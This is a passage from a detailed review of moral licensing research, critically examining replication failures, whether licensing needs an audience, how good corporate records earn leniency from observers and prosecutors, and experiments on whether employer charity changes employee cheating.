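A decline in Americans' prejudice since 2001, or in their willingness to express it, seems unlikely to explain the result, because participants without credentials favored White people and men more strongly than the original control group had. Another possible explanation is that choosing the best candidate did not feel like a good deed. When Xiao and colleagues asked at the end, participants did say that hiring the Black candidate made someone less likely to be racist, and hiring the woman less likely to be sexist. But they may not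 have thought about this until asked, in which case the hiring task gave them no credentials when it mattered.

A reviewer suggested that choosing a woman made some participants think of affirmative action, and that they then insisted on treating the sexes equally. Xiao and colleagues had no data to test this. The suggestion could explain the reversal, but it would also mean that how people interpret a good deed depends on the politics of the time, which would make it hard to predict when the deed will lead to licensing.

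### The Berkeley audit

Researchers who choose which experiments to repeat may pick famous or doubtful ones. Donnelly and colleagues reduced this bias by drawing experiments at random. From 224 articles connected to two reviews of licensing research, they identified about 110 experiments in 53 papers that tested for licensing and could run online. Doctoral students in a seminar at the University of California, Berkeley, each repeated one experiment with 2.5 times as many participants as the original. They registered their methods in advance, and a second student checked each student's work.

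The analysis covered 25 findings. Some experiments counted twice, because their authors had predicted licensing in one condition and something else in another.

| Result | Original findings | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

Two replications (8%) found licensing, and one of those results was only marginally significant. Five found the opposite effect, consistency. In 80% of cases, the effect was smaller than in the original study. Donnelly and colleagues calculated that the typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in its replication.

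The audit is strong evidence that the original studies overstated licensing, but weaker evidence that licensing does not exist. An original experiment with 84 participants would require a replication with 210, which would have only about a 13% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11. A small, universal licensing effect would therefore also produce mostly null results. But it would almost never produce significant consistency effects, so it does not easily explain why five of the 25 results showed them. It is more plausible that good deeds have small effects whose direction depends on the situation.

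The few significant results also resemble the pattern that Ferguson and colleagues found. The two licensing results concerned dishonest reporting of income and other immoral acts, while the five consistency results concerned charitable giving and environmental behavior. With so few cases, the resemblance could be a coincidence, and the failed replications of the green-shopping experiment, which measured cheating, are evidence against the pattern.

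### Does licensing need an audience?

Rotella and colleagues offer the main defense of the original research, arguing that licensing is about reputation. Someone who has impressed an audience can behave a little worse and still look good, but someone alone at a computer has no audience. Because researchers have moved many of their experiments online, they may have removed the conditions that produce the effect.

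To test this, two coders rated how visible participants' actions were to others. People answering alone or online counted as unobserved. People sharing a room with others who were not directly watching counted as partly observed, and people who responded to an experimenter, or knew that someone would see their answers, counted as explicitly observed. The team then corrected each group's average with robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which combines 36 models with different assumptions about whether there is an effect, how much it varies and how publication bias works, and gives more weight to those that fit the data better.

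| Observation | Effects | Participants | Average before correction | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Some or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The analysis also gives a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is not. It was 9.14 for explicitly observed participants, moderate evidence for licensing, and 0.11 for unobserved participants, about equally strong evidence against it. The paper is inconsistent on the second figure, as its results section gives 0.36, which would be only weak evidence against licensing.

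This argument is serious because the team registered its prediction before the analysis and the observed studies gave fairly similar results. Explicit observation still predicted larger effects after the team accounted for publication status and whether a study took place in person. If the team is right, the Berkeley audit did not test licensing under the conditions where it occurs, because all its replications were online. The same applies to Xiao and colleagues, who acknowledged the limitation and called for further replications in settings where participants care about their reputations.

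But the case rests almost entirely on 11 effects from 546 people, or about 50 per effect. With 25 people in each group, a result has to reach about 0.57 to be significant, so selective publication would produce an average close to the uncorrected 0.65 even if the true effect were much smaller. Kuper and Bott's line would predict an average of about 0.33 for studies of this size, so the observed effects exceed the usual inflation. But correction methods are unreliable with so few results, and the interval around the corrected 0.51 runs from 0.00 to 0.79. When Rotella and colleagues tried six other sets of starting assumptions, the estimate ranged from 0.22 to 0.47, and one set gave slight evidence against an effect.

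The comparison is also correlational, because nobody randomly assigned the 119 effects to be observed or unobserved. Studies in which an experimenter watches participants may differ from anonymous surveys in other ways. Rotella and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they had too few studies to examine combinations of features. The uncorrected averages rise steadily with observation, as a reputation account would predict, but after correction people in a shared room show no more licensing than people alone, so this middle group no longer supports that account.

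Individual experiments give mixed evidence on whether licensing depends on who is watching. If licensing protects a reputation, it should work best when the same people see both the good deed and the later choice. Yet in a very small study, Monin and Miller found licensing even when a second experimenter supposedly knew nothing of the first task. Ferguson and colleagues describe one study that found licensing only when both acts were public, and another that found it only when the later act was private. Their own meta-analysis detected no difference in licensing between studies that tried to make the two tasks seem to have separate audiences and studies that did not.

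A lack of observation could explain why choosing a Black consultant did nothing in the registered report, but it does not readily explain why choosing a woman had the opposite effect. Xiao and colleagues also measured how much participants generally cared about their reputations, and found no sign that credentials mattered more to those who cared most. They warned against treating this as a test of observation, because someone who cares about their reputation may still not feel watched while filling in an online survey.

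If observation turns out to matter, the anonymous online studies may be a poor guide to companies, where executives make many decisions in front of colleagues, boards and reporters. Experiments in which people were observed may not be much better, because most of the audiences were strangers who knew little else about the participants, while a board may have known an executive for years.

Researchers could test this directly and affordably by randomly assigning people to do a good deed or a neutral task, and to act in front of someone or alone throughout. If the licensing effect is about 0.5 with an audience and zero without one, roughly 120 people in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the effect with an audience is only 0.22, the lowest of the alternative estimates, the test would need about 650 people per group.

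## When others excuse an organization because of its good record

A good record could lead a company to behave worse even if nobody inside it feels virtuous. If customers, investors and prosecutors are more lenient toward companies with good records, such a company loses less when something goes wrong, and a manager who expects this may take risks he would otherwise avoid. This still counts as moral licensing, since the definition covers people who hold back for fear of either feeling or appearing immoral. Because this effect depends on how outsiders treat the company, the failed replications of experiments on people's own conduct are only weak evidence against it.

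Suppose that a shortcut would save the company an amount G, that the chance of exposure is q, and that exposure normally costs P in fines and lost business. If observers take a fraction r off that cost because of the company's record, a manager who cares only about money will take the shortcut if

G > q × P × (1 − r)

In an invented example, the shortcut saves $3 million and has a 20% chance of being exposed, which would normally cost $20 million. The expected cost is $4 million, so the manager doesn't take the shortcut. If a good record cuts the cost of exposure by 30%, the expected cost falls to $2.8 million and the shortcut becomes profitable. If a good record instead makes observers harsher, r is negative and the manager has more reason to avoid the shortcut.

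Studies of observers can show whether r is positive. They cannot show whether managers know this or act on it.

### Which wrongs people excuse

Effron and Monin (2010), in *Letting people off the hook*, had participants judge a person's wrongdoing after learning about that person's good deeds. In a pilot study, the good deeds made participants more forgiving. Two further studies examined whether it mattered how clear the wrongdoing was and whether it was in the same domain as the good deeds.

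Participants excused blatant wrongdoing only if the good deeds were in a different domain. Having fought drug use among teenagers helped a person who had committed sexual harassment, but having fought sexual harassment did not, because the person then looked like a hypocrite. When it was unclear whether the behavior was harassment, either kind of good deed helped.

| | Good deeds in the same domain | Good deeds in a different domain |
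|---|---|---|
| Blatant wrong | No leniency, because the person seems hypocritical | Leniency |
| Ambiguous wrong | Leniency, and the act looks less like a wrong | Leniency, but the act looks no different |

Moral credentials would explain why good deeds make an ambiguous act in the same domain look more innocent, while leniency after good deeds in a different domain seems more like the result of moral credit. These results date from the same period as many licensing experiments that later failed to replicate, so they would be more convincing if other teams had closely replicated the studies.

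Chen, Hang and colleagues, in *Corporate Social (Ir) responsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy*, applied the same ideas to companies. They invented a retailer that tried to reduce rural youth unemployment. In one version, it gave £2 million every year regardless of its profits. In another, it gave 30% of the industry average and sometimes nothing. In one experiment, 190 British participants read one of these profiles, or a profile with no record at all, and then an article about corporate harm to birds. Those who had read about the yearly £2 million thought the retailer less hypocritical. In two further experiments, participants saw more hypocrisy when the good works and the harm concerned the same issue than when they concerned different ones.

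Chen and colleagues think that a strong record makes a company seem warm, which makes its motives seem genuine. Their first experiment does not support this role for warmth. The strong record raised the company's sincerity ratings by 2.04 points, and by 2.21 points after they accounted for warmth. If warmth explained some of the effect, the second figure should have been smaller. They attribute the unexpected direction to their warmth scale, on which low numbers meant more warmth. But reversing the scale changes the sign of both the link between the record and warmth and the link between warmth and sincerity, so the two changes cancel out.

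Earlier experiments gave less encouraging results. Chen and colleagues cite Shim and Yang (2016), who found that a company's CSR history had no effect on perceived hypocrisy, and Wagner and colleagues (2009), who found that companies looked more hypocritical when their CSR came before the wrongdoing than when it came after. The second result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' own findings. Good works begun after a scandal may look like an attempt to make amends, whereas a company that did them beforehand may seem to have broken its word. Neither comparison shows how the company would have looked with no good works at all.

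### Reputation as insurance

In *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, Godfrey (2005) argued that this leniency is worth money to shareholders. Much of a company's value lies in its relationships, such as employees' loyalty, suppliers' trust and customers' attachment to a brand. A scandal can destroy these relationships, and ordinary insurance does not cover them. Corporate giving can protect them by building what he called "moral capital".

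Godfrey explains this with the idea of *mens rea*, or a guilty mind, from criminal law. People punish deliberate harm more severely than accidents, but outsiders usually cannot see what a company's managers knew or intended. They therefore judge intent by the company's record, and give a generous company the benefit of the doubt. Godfrey told Management Issues, in *doing good boosts corporate karma*, that after a lapse such a company's "fines will be less, boycotts may be shorter".

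The guilty-mind argument in Godfrey's theory is closer to moral credentials than to moral credits, because a company's good record changes what people think happened. The record should therefore protect the company best when its intentions are in doubt. Godfrey's own summary of the theory, "good deeds earn chits", sounds more like credits.

Giving builds moral capital only if the audience approves of the cause and believes the company is sincere. Godfrey's example is AT&T, the American telephone company, which had long supported the family-planning organization Planned Parenthood but stopped in 1990 under pressure from anti-abortion groups. By Godfrey's account, the company lost moral capital with both sides, because abortion-rights supporters could conclude that it had never believed in the cause and opponents could see that it had changed its mind only under pressure.

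Godfrey recommends giving because it benefits shareholders, but that benefit depends on people seeing the giving as sincere rather than as an attempt to win favor. He accepts that giving is unlikely to offer much protection if its motive looks purely economic.

Ordinary insurance can also make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. If a good reputation works like insurance, it could have the same effect on managers. This would resemble risk compensation, except that the safeguard protects the company rather than the people it might harm. Godfrey's theory makes this plausible but does not show that managers behave this way.

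Researchers have looked for the insurance effect in share prices. In an event study, they estimate how a company's share price would have moved without a piece of news, and subtract this from how it actually moved. The difference is the abnormal return. If a good record protects companies, those with one should have smaller abnormal losses after bad news.

Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The relationship between corporate social responsibility and shareholder value*, tested this idea with an event study of 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. CSR aimed at society at large reduced shareholders' losses, but CSR aimed at trading partners did not. This fits the theory, since treating suppliers well is good business anyway and so reveals less about a company's character.

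Shiu and Yang (2016), in *Does Engagement in Corporate Social Responsibility Provide Strategic Insurance-Like Effects?*, used a larger sample of 1,384 pieces of bad news about 399 big American companies, taken from the *Wall Street Journal*. A company's current CSR score made no detectable difference. Its long-term score, which combined the previous three years and gave the most weight to the latest, predicted smaller losses over the seven days around the news (coefficient 0.0095, standard error 0.0041). For returns on a single day, the coefficient was 0.0015 (standard error 0.0011), which is significant only at the lenient 10% level and only in a one-sided test.

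These results only weakly support the insurance theory. The statistical models explained less than 4% of the variation in stock returns, and some of the reported statistics are inconsistent with each other. One model has an F-statistic, a measure of overall fit, of about 590, but an ordinary regression with that many events and that little explained variation would give about 15. Companies also choose their own CSR programs. Those with long records may be better run or have milder scandals, and either could explain why their shares fell less.

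### Smaller penalties for bribery

Leniency by prosecutors is easier to measure, at least for foreign bribery. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 forbids American companies from bribing foreign officials, and official guidelines link the penalty to the revenue the bribe brought in. Researchers can therefore check whether companies with better reputations pay less for what looks like the same offense.

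Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019), in *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied 131 bribery cases against listed American companies from 1989 to 2016. They related the ratio of each penalty to the bribe revenue to the company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) score, measured relative to others in its industry that year.

Almost all these cases ended in a settlement, so Hong and colleagues modeled the penalty as the result of bargaining. In their model, the two sides settle halfway between what the government expects to gain if talks fail and what the company expects to lose. Suppose the government expects to collect $12 million after its legal costs, and the company expects to lose $18 million including its own. They would settle at $15 million. If both sides think a jury would go easier on a well-liked company, these figures might fall to $8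 million and $14 million, and the settlement would be $11 million. Prosecutors might also trust the company more, which would also lower the settlement.

In a simple comparison, companies with a one-point higher ESG score had penalties about 30% lower, or $6.6 million less than the average of $22 million. But companies with better scores may also commit less serious bribery, in ways that the revenue figures miss. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for something that might raise a company's score without affecting its bribes, and chose the length of the legal code in the company's headquarters state, adjusted for population. They reasoned that more regulation pushes companies to behave responsibly at home but does not govern their foreign subsidiaries.

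When they used only the differences in scores that this measure predicted, the estimated discount rose to 65%, or $14.3 million. These figures are too high because they analyzed the logarithm of the penalty ratio and read the coefficient of −0.65 directly as a percentage, which works only for small coefficients. The correct reduction is about 48%, or $10.5 million at the average penalty. The same correction lowers the 30% from the simple comparison to 26%.

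The method works only if the length of a state's legal code has no other connection with the penalty. States with longer codes relative to their population had higher earnings and paid their judges more, but the estimate did not shrink when Hong and colleagues adjusted for these differences. Companies in those states might also have better lawyers. The researchers had to estimate the bribe revenue in 48 of the 131 cases, which adds uncertainty.

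The timing of the ESG scores is also a problem. The study used the score from the year of the settlement, or from 2009 if the settlement came later, but the average bribery scheme had run for more than five years. Some companies may have improved their scores after committing the offense. The lower penalties would still be evidence of leniency, but they would not show that the companies had a good record when managers decided to bribe.

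The study may also miss some leniency, because it includes only companies that prosecutors pursued. Those companies had an average raw ESG score of about −1, compared with 0.1 for rated companies generally. This may be because responsible companies bribe less or because prosecutors are more willing to leave them alone.

Some companies seem to expect a good image to help in court. Hong and colleagues cite Cohen and Gurun (2018), who found that companies facing jury trials directed advertising and good works to the areas where jurors were likely to live. But these companies were trying to limit the damage from something already done, so the finding does not show that the prospect of leniency encouraged the original wrongdoing.

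### When a good record makes things worse

A record of good works can also count against a company. According to Chen and colleagues, Janney and Gove (2011) found that stock market investors tended to punish companies more harshly when their wrongdoing was in the same domain as their good works.

This evidence does not show that a company is better off with no record than with one it has betrayed. Janney and Gove compared companies with records in the same domain only to companies with records in different ones. In Effron and Monin's study, a record in the same domain failed to excuse a blatant wrong, but that does not mean it made the judgment harsher. A company may simply lose the leniency it would otherwise have received.

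Some managers nevertheless act as if a good reputation exposes them to greater penalties. Carlos and Lewis (2018), whose work Chen and colleagues describe, found that some companies kept quiet about their membership of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, an environmental certification, to avoid looking hypocritical. The threat was greater for companies that already had a strong reputation in the same domain. The finding doesn't show how the public would have reacted, but it is evidence that a good reputation doesn't always make managers feel safe.

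There is better evidence that people dislike good deeds done for selfish reasons. In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) repeated two experiments by the psychologists Newman and Cain with 501 Americans, after registering their methods. Participants read about a department-store owner who wanted good publicity to bring in more customers. Some read that he gave several million dollars to a children's hospital, and others that he spent the money on advertising. On average, they rated the donor 5.28 out of 9 and the advertiser 6.76, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. They also thought the donor was more deceptive, even though he had the same motive as the advertiser and had helped sick children.

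The effect reversed when the researchers told participants what else each man could have done with the money. Participants rated the donor 6.56 when told he could have bought advertising instead, and the advertiser 5.58 when told he could have given to charity. People seem to compare a donor with someone who gives for purer reasons, unless a reminder makes them compare him with someone who gives nothing.

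In the other experiment, participants imagined deciding whether to hire a fundraiser who would keep a share of what he raised. Those who imagined running a charity were willing to give up more money to avoid hiring him than those who imagined running a corporation. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that people would let a cause lose money to stop someone from profiting from it.

Neither experiment involved wrongdoing by the company, and the researchers told participants about the selfish motive. Real companies rarely advertise such motives, so the result is most relevant when a lawsuit or leaked memo reveals that managers saw their good works as a way to protect the company's reputation. The insurance-like protection Godfrey describes might fail in those cases.

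Observers may also object to a company that excuses itself. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* contrasts the theory that hypocrites send false signals about their morality with the theory that they enjoy moral benefits they do not deserve, such as feeling less guilty than they should, even if they have deceived nobody. If the second theory is right, a chief executive who responds to a scandal by listing the company's donations could look hypocritical even if every donation was real and sincere.

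### When a reputation lowers the cost of a lapse

The calculation for the shortcut left out the damage to the reputation itself. Let L be the value of the standing that the company would lose if the shortcut came to light. The manager now takes it only if

G > q × [P × (1 − r) + L]

In the earlier example, the 30% discount made the shortcut worthwhile. It would no longer be worthwhile if exposure also destroyed more than $1 million of the reputation's value. A good reputation therefore makes misconduct cheaper only if the leniency it brings is worth more than the part of the reputation at risk.

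Shiu and Yang give one reason to think L can be large. They found that the protection disappeared after a second piece of bad news, and they compared this to falling off a "credibility cliff". A company that uses up its goodwill on an avoidable shortcut will have none left for an accident. But a manager who expects to leave soon may not care. Godfrey sets this problem aside by assuming that managers act in shareholders' interests.

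An example illustrates the other conditions. Suppose the factory manager's company has campaigned for clean air for years, at real expense, and its neighbors also care about clean air. If a monitor records a brief rise in emissions, people may well accept that a fault caused it. If the company instead overcharges its customers, the campaign may still earn it some leniency, because clean air has nothing to do with prices. But if an investigation shows that the manager deliberately switched off the filters, the campaign is unlikely to help and could make people angrier. The same is true if documents show that the company ran the campaign only to keep regulators away.

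A manager who understood all this would have little reason to break the company's best-known promise openly. He would have more reason to take risks in areas the promise does not cover, or in borderline cases where he could plausibly claim to have kept it.

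## How employees behave when their employer does good

Most employees gain little when prosecutors or investors are lenient with their company. The company's good works can make employees less careful only by changing how they see themselves or how they feel about their employer.

### How a license could pass from firm to worker

An employee who spends a Saturday painting a school with her colleagues has done a good deed herself. If she then pads her expenses, her behavior would match the pattern moral licensing is supposed to follow in the laboratory. More often, the company donates money and she reads about it in a newsletter. She might still take some of the credit because she belongs to a company that helps schools. Psychologists call this vicarious licensing, and it requires her to treat someone else's deed as evidence about her own character.

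It is not always reasonable for employees to treat their employer's good deeds as evidence of their own good character. By the logic of Bénabou and Tirole's model, working for a generous company is some evidence of an employee's good character if she turned down better pay to join, but almost none if she took the first job she could get.

How a company describes its good works may also affect licensing. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2017) cites a study by Kouchaki and Jami, who found more licensing when a charitable message praised the consumers reading it than when it praised the company.

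An employer's generosity could also make people behave better, because they are reluctant to cheat someone they like. List and Momeni built a model with both effects. In a simplified version, a worker cheats if

b > g + a

where b is what she gains by cheating, g is the guilt she would feel, and a is her reluctance to hurt this particular employer. Suppose that skipping a task would save her time worth 10 cents, and that guilt and goodwill count for 8 and 4 cents. She does the task. The company then announces a donation, which makes her feel virtuous and halves her guilt to 4 cents. If her goodwill rises only to 5 cents, the total falls to 9 and she skips the task. If it rises to 7, the total is 11 and she still does it.

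In the model, a donation can only increase goodwill. But a worker who thinks the money should have gone into her wages may like her employer less. She would then cheat more without feeling any more virtuous, and an experimenter who measured only cheating could mistake her resentment for moral licensing.

### A transcription job with room to cheat

Between October 2016 and January 2017, List and Momeni hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where workers do short tasks for small payments. The workers, who did not know they were in an experiment, had to type out ten short passages scanned from old German books. The researchers chose this task because it would be tedious for people in the United States and India.

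Workers received 10% of their wage on accepting the contract and the rest after submitting all ten images. They could mark an image as unreadable without losing pay, and one image in ten was too blurry to read. The researchers counted workers as cheating if they marked a clear image as unreadable or took the first 10% and never finished. The researchers had approved everyone's work on MTurk before offering the contract, so cheating could not damage a worker's rating.

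Failing to finish is a weaker measure of cheating than misreporting a clear image, because some workers who stopped may have meant to complete the job. It also accounts for most of the cheating. Among workers who earned $1.20 and read nothing about a donation, 15.9% failed to finish and 5.6% misreported a clear image.

The researchers randomly divided 3,188 workers among six groups, and 3,022 accepted the contract. Workers in four of the groups read that the company was giving UNICEF's education programs a sum equal to a percentage of its wage bill. One of these groups also read that the donation was "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project."

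| Wage | Donation, as a share of wages | Message | Workers who accepted | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | None | None | 502 | 20.9% |
| $1.26 | None | None | 504 | 19.8% |
| $1.20 | 5% | Company donates | 507 | 24.7% |
| $1.20 | 5% | Company donates on workers' behalf | 505 | 27.1% |
| $1.20 | 5% | Company donates, shown before workers accepted | 500 | 22.6% |
| $0.90 | 40% | Company donates | 504 | 30.0% |

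The "on behalf of" wording was the main test of licensing, because it should make workers feel that the donation was partly theirs. Showing the message before workers accepted the job tested for selection, since they could turn it down after learning what sort of employer it was. The $1.26 and $0.90 groups tested what happens when a company moves part of a fixed budget from wages to charity.

At a wage of $1.20, 25.9% of the workers who read either message after accepting cheated, compared with 20.9% of those who read no message. The difference of 5 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.034), with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 9.4 points. The effect size is about 0.12, close to the 0.11 that Ferguson and colleagues found outside foot-in-the-door studies. The additional cheating was fairly minor. The average cheater skipped 6.6 images in the groups that read a message and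 7.4 in the group that did not.

### Why the two versions give different figures

List and Momeni's working paper reports a 20% increase in the number of workers who misbehaved, in a sample of more than 3,000. The abstract of the journal version, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, reports a 24% increase in a sample of more than 1,500.

The two versions most likely differ because they use different groups from the same experiment, which had 3,022 workers in six groups. Three of those groups, with 1,514 workers in total, were offered $1.20. One read no message, and the other two read one after accepting the job. In these three groups, 20.9% of workers cheated without a message and 25.9% cheated with one, an increase of 24%. Including the group that read the message before accepting lowers the second figure to 24.8%, an increase of 19%, which is close to the 20% in the working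 paper. Either way, only four or five more workers per hundred cheated in the groups that read a message.

Including the extra group also weakens the evidence, raising the p-value from 0.034 to about 0.08 on the same statistical test. One reason to leave the group out is that its workers could decide whether to work for a charitable company. But about 95% of workers accepted the job whether or not they had read the message, so selection can hardly have changed who did the work. In practice, this group was a second test of the plain donation message, and its cheating rate was only 1.7 percentage points higher than that of the group with no message.

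### A license or a grudge?

List and Momeni base their case for licensing mainly on the wording of the message. More workers cheated when the message said the donation was made on their behalf (27.1%) than when it presented the donation as the company's (24.7%). In their conclusion, they describe this difference as just short of significance. That is fair for misreported images (p = 0.11), but the same test gives a p-value of about 0.37 for the overall share of cheaters, so that difference could easily be chance.

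Even a clear difference would not rule out resentment, because a worker who would rather have had the money might be more annoyed to learn that the company had given it away in her name.

In the wage comparison, cheating rose from 19.8% among workers who earned $1.26 with no donation to 30.0% among those who earned $0.90 with the largest donation. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reported that cheating was directly related to spending on corporate social responsibility. But pay fell as donations rose, and no group earned $0.90 without a donation, so lower pay may explain much of the increase. Resentment may also explain much of it, since the company gave away 36 cents for every 90 cents it paid a worker.

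The accuracy of the transcriptions is some evidence against resentment. Resentful workers might well type carelessly, but the groups that read a donation message made about as many errors as the group that did not. The researchers argue that careless typing causes little guilt, so workers don't need a moral license for it. This fits moral licensing, although resentful workers could also have chosen to retaliate by skipping images because it was quicker.

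Cassar and Meier (2017), in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, found that donations can discourage workers. They worked with an Italian pharmaceutical distributor that paid MTurk workers $1.50 to write three advertising slogans and invited them to write more. The company offered some workers a 75-cent bonus and promised others a 75-cent donation to Doctors Without Borders. In some groups, it would pay the bonus or donation only if the worker wrote three more slogans, while in others it would pay regardless. The table gives the share of workers who wrote more than three slogans.

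| | Company pays regardless | Company pays only for three more slogans |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus to the worker | 71% | 84% |
| Donation to charity | 54% | 49% |

With neither a bonus nor a donation, the share was about 62%.

Cassar and Meier think that workers judge their employer by its motives. A company that donates only when workers produce more seems to be using charity for profit, and workers rated it slightly less socially responsible than one that donated unconditionally (7.30 out of 10 compared with 7.64). Making the donation conditional lowered the share of workers who wrote extra slogans from 54% to 49%, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The share fell by 11 percentage points among workers who gave or volunteered little themselves and hardly changed among those who gave or volunteered more.

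Even the unconditional donation did worse than offering nothing. Workers may still have suspected the company's motives, as the researchers suggest, but some may simply have wanted the 75 cents. Extra slogans were optional, so nobody who stopped at three did anything wrong. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that donations can only increase workers' goodwill.

Workers might also take a donation as a sign that the employer is lenient. List and Momeni accept that they cannot rule this out. Cassar and Meier cite a 2016 study by Vanessa Burbano, who found that MTurk workers expected better treatment from socially responsible employers. Workers who expect better treatment may also expect to get away with more, and misbehaving for that reason is closer to risk compensation than to licensing.

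Researchers could separate these explanations by having an outside donor, instead of the company, give the same amount in the workers' names. The workers would have as much reason to feel virtuous but no reason to resent the company's spending or to think the company lenient.

### Experiments in which good works reduced cheating

Some companies may already use corporate social responsibility (CSR) to keep their staff honest. Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, cite Flammer and Luo's finding that companies do more for their employees when unemployment benefits rise and workers have less to fear from losing their jobs. That finding doesn't show whether CSR improves conduct, which Burbano and Chiles tested in two studies.

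In the first study, about 200 full-time American employees imagined making market-research calls for an eyewear company. Some read that the company gave glasses to a child in need for every pair it sold. Others read that customers got a second pair free. The charitable message did not make participants more likely to feel that they would be doing good by working there, which vicarious licensing requires. It made those who thought the company was doing good less willing to lie to it, apparently because they would feel worse about lying, but it made those who did not think so more willing to lie.

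This is the most direct test of vicarious licensing among these studies, but the job was imaginary and 200 people are too few to rule out a small effect. Participants also gave their opinion of the company after saying whether they would lie to it, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

In the second study, 697 people on MTurk actually did the job. The researchers secretly owned the five phone numbers on each worker's list, so they knew who had left the required voicemails. After adjustment for workers' characteristics, the charitable message reduced false reports by 0.65 calls out of five, about as much as signing an honor code did. The message had no effect on false claims for bonuses.

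In *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2022) then ran a larger experiment in which 3,907 workers had to paste text into contact forms on five websites that the researchers secretly controlled. After starting the job, some workers read that the company gave 5% of its profits to good causes, some read that it valued honesty and fairness, and others read neither message. Half of each group also learned that the company would check a sample of the work.

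Without the threat of checks, 18.8% of workers who read about the donations skipped at least one website, compared with 22.0% of those who read no message. This difference was not statistically significant (p is about 0.15). After statistical adjustments, it grew to 5 percentage points and became significant. But one adjustment was for the time each worker spent on the job, which skipping websites shortens. Adjusting for something that cheating affects can bias the estimate in either direction, so the unadjusted figures are safer.

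In the transcription experiment, cheating was 3.8 points higher with the plain donation message, which was also not a significant difference (p = 0.157). Similar messages were thus associated with differences of similar size in opposite directions, and either could be due to chance. Only the message with the "on behalf of all workers" wording significantly increased cheating by itself, and Burbano and Chiles consider that wording unlike the way most companies describe their good works.

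The larger experiment also found little benefit from either message when workers knew that the company might check their work. Burbano and Chiles suggest that the threat of checks made workers feel less trusted, and therefore less inclined to share the company's values. Among workers who faced possible checks, 72% agreed that the employer trusted its workers, compared with 78% of those who did not.

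One result does look like licensing by people's own good deeds. Workers who said they gave or volunteered more were 3 percentage points more likely to skip a website and 4 percentage points more likely to claim a false bonus. The researchers worried that people who had cheated might exaggerate their good works to feel better, so they surveyed the workers again four months later under another employer's name. About half replied, and their answers were similar. Guilt after the job is therefore a less likely explanation, but workers who lied to an employer for 25 cents may also have exaggerated their charity work in both surveys.

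### Who joins the company

Good works can also affect a company's conduct by changing who works there. Suppose 20% of an ordinary company's staff would cheat, while a company with a charitable mission attracts more honest people, only 10% of whom would cheat if they worked elsewhere. If the mission raises that figure to 14%, the company still has less cheating than its rivals, even though its mission has made its staff behave worse. Conversely, a mission that improves employees' conduct could still leave a company with more cheating than its rivals if it attracts less honest people.

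Comparing mission-driven companies with ordinary ones cannot show whether a mission licenses misconduct, because a mission can affect both who joins and how they behave afterward. The transcription experiment could not separate these effects well, because almost everyone accepted the job. Burbano and Chiles avoided selection by showing their messages only after workers had started, so their results reflect only changes in conduct.

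For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List created a company, hired real workers, and used data from more than 1,100 job seekers to compare how CSR and pay affected who joined and how they then worked. According to Cassar and Meier's summary, jobs with a CSR element attract more productive workers and lead to better work. However, productive workers can still be dishonest or break rules.

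Burbano (2016) found that workers would accept lower pay from a socially responsible employer. This self-selection matters for licensing because someone who gives up income to join a company has made a sacrifice of her own, so she has a better claim to credit for its good works than an MTurk worker who learns about them halfway through a job. She may also be more committed to the cause, which would make moral consistency more likely.

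*Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano 2019) found that a message about an employer's charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work, especially if they were prosocially inclined. The overall result was the opposite of the slogan experiment's, but in both experiments people who cared about good causes responded better than those who did not. A company that recruits such people should therefore expect a better response to its good works than these experiments found among online workers in general.

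### From piecework to professional careers

All the real misconduct in these experiments came from people doing short jobs online. The transcription workers worked for about 20 minutes for an employer they would probably never deal with again. At the $1.20 wage, the donation was six cents per worker. Nobody had colleagues to disappoint or a promotion to lose, and few had reason to think of the company's values as their own.

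List and Momeni acknowledge that permanent employees may respond differently. A salaried professional who joined a company for its mission, including an AI company, may identify with it so strongly that vicarious licensing has a much larger effect on her. That identification could also make her more careful to live up to the mission. She also works in front of people whose opinion matters to her. If Rotella and colleagues are right that licensing depends on an audience, anonymous piecework should produce very little licensing, and the extra cheating among transcription workers probably has another explanation.

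The kind of misconduct matters even more. Every worker who cheated in these experiments did so at the employer's expense, so goodwill towards the employer was a reason to behave. A professional may instead hide a defect or mislead a regulator because she believes that this will help her company. Goodwill is then a reason for misconduct, and she breaks the rule if

b + a > g

A mission that makes employees more loyal could stop them from padding their expenses but make them more willing to conceal a danger to the public, even if it never makes them feel virtuous.

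## Executives and firms: does social responsibility precede misconduct?

A chief executive can cut a safety budget or put off a recall, so licensing at the top of a company could do far more harm than an online worker skipping a few images. Few researchers have tested whether it happens. Feldmann, Halfina and colleagues (2022), in *Moral licensing and corporate social responsibility*, searched leading journals for work from 2012 to 2021 and ended up with 14 articles, some of which did not address corporate social responsibility (CSR). Their main evidence that CSR leads to misconduct came from List and Momeni's transcription experiment and a study of 49 large American firms.

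### Forty-nine large firms

Ormiston and Wong (2013), in *License to Ill*, asked whether companies that had treated their stakeholders well later treated them badly. Stakeholders are the people a company affects, such as its employees, customers and neighbors. Ormiston and Wong predicted that corporate social responsibility (CSR) would earn leaders moral credits, which would free them to behave less ethically afterward.

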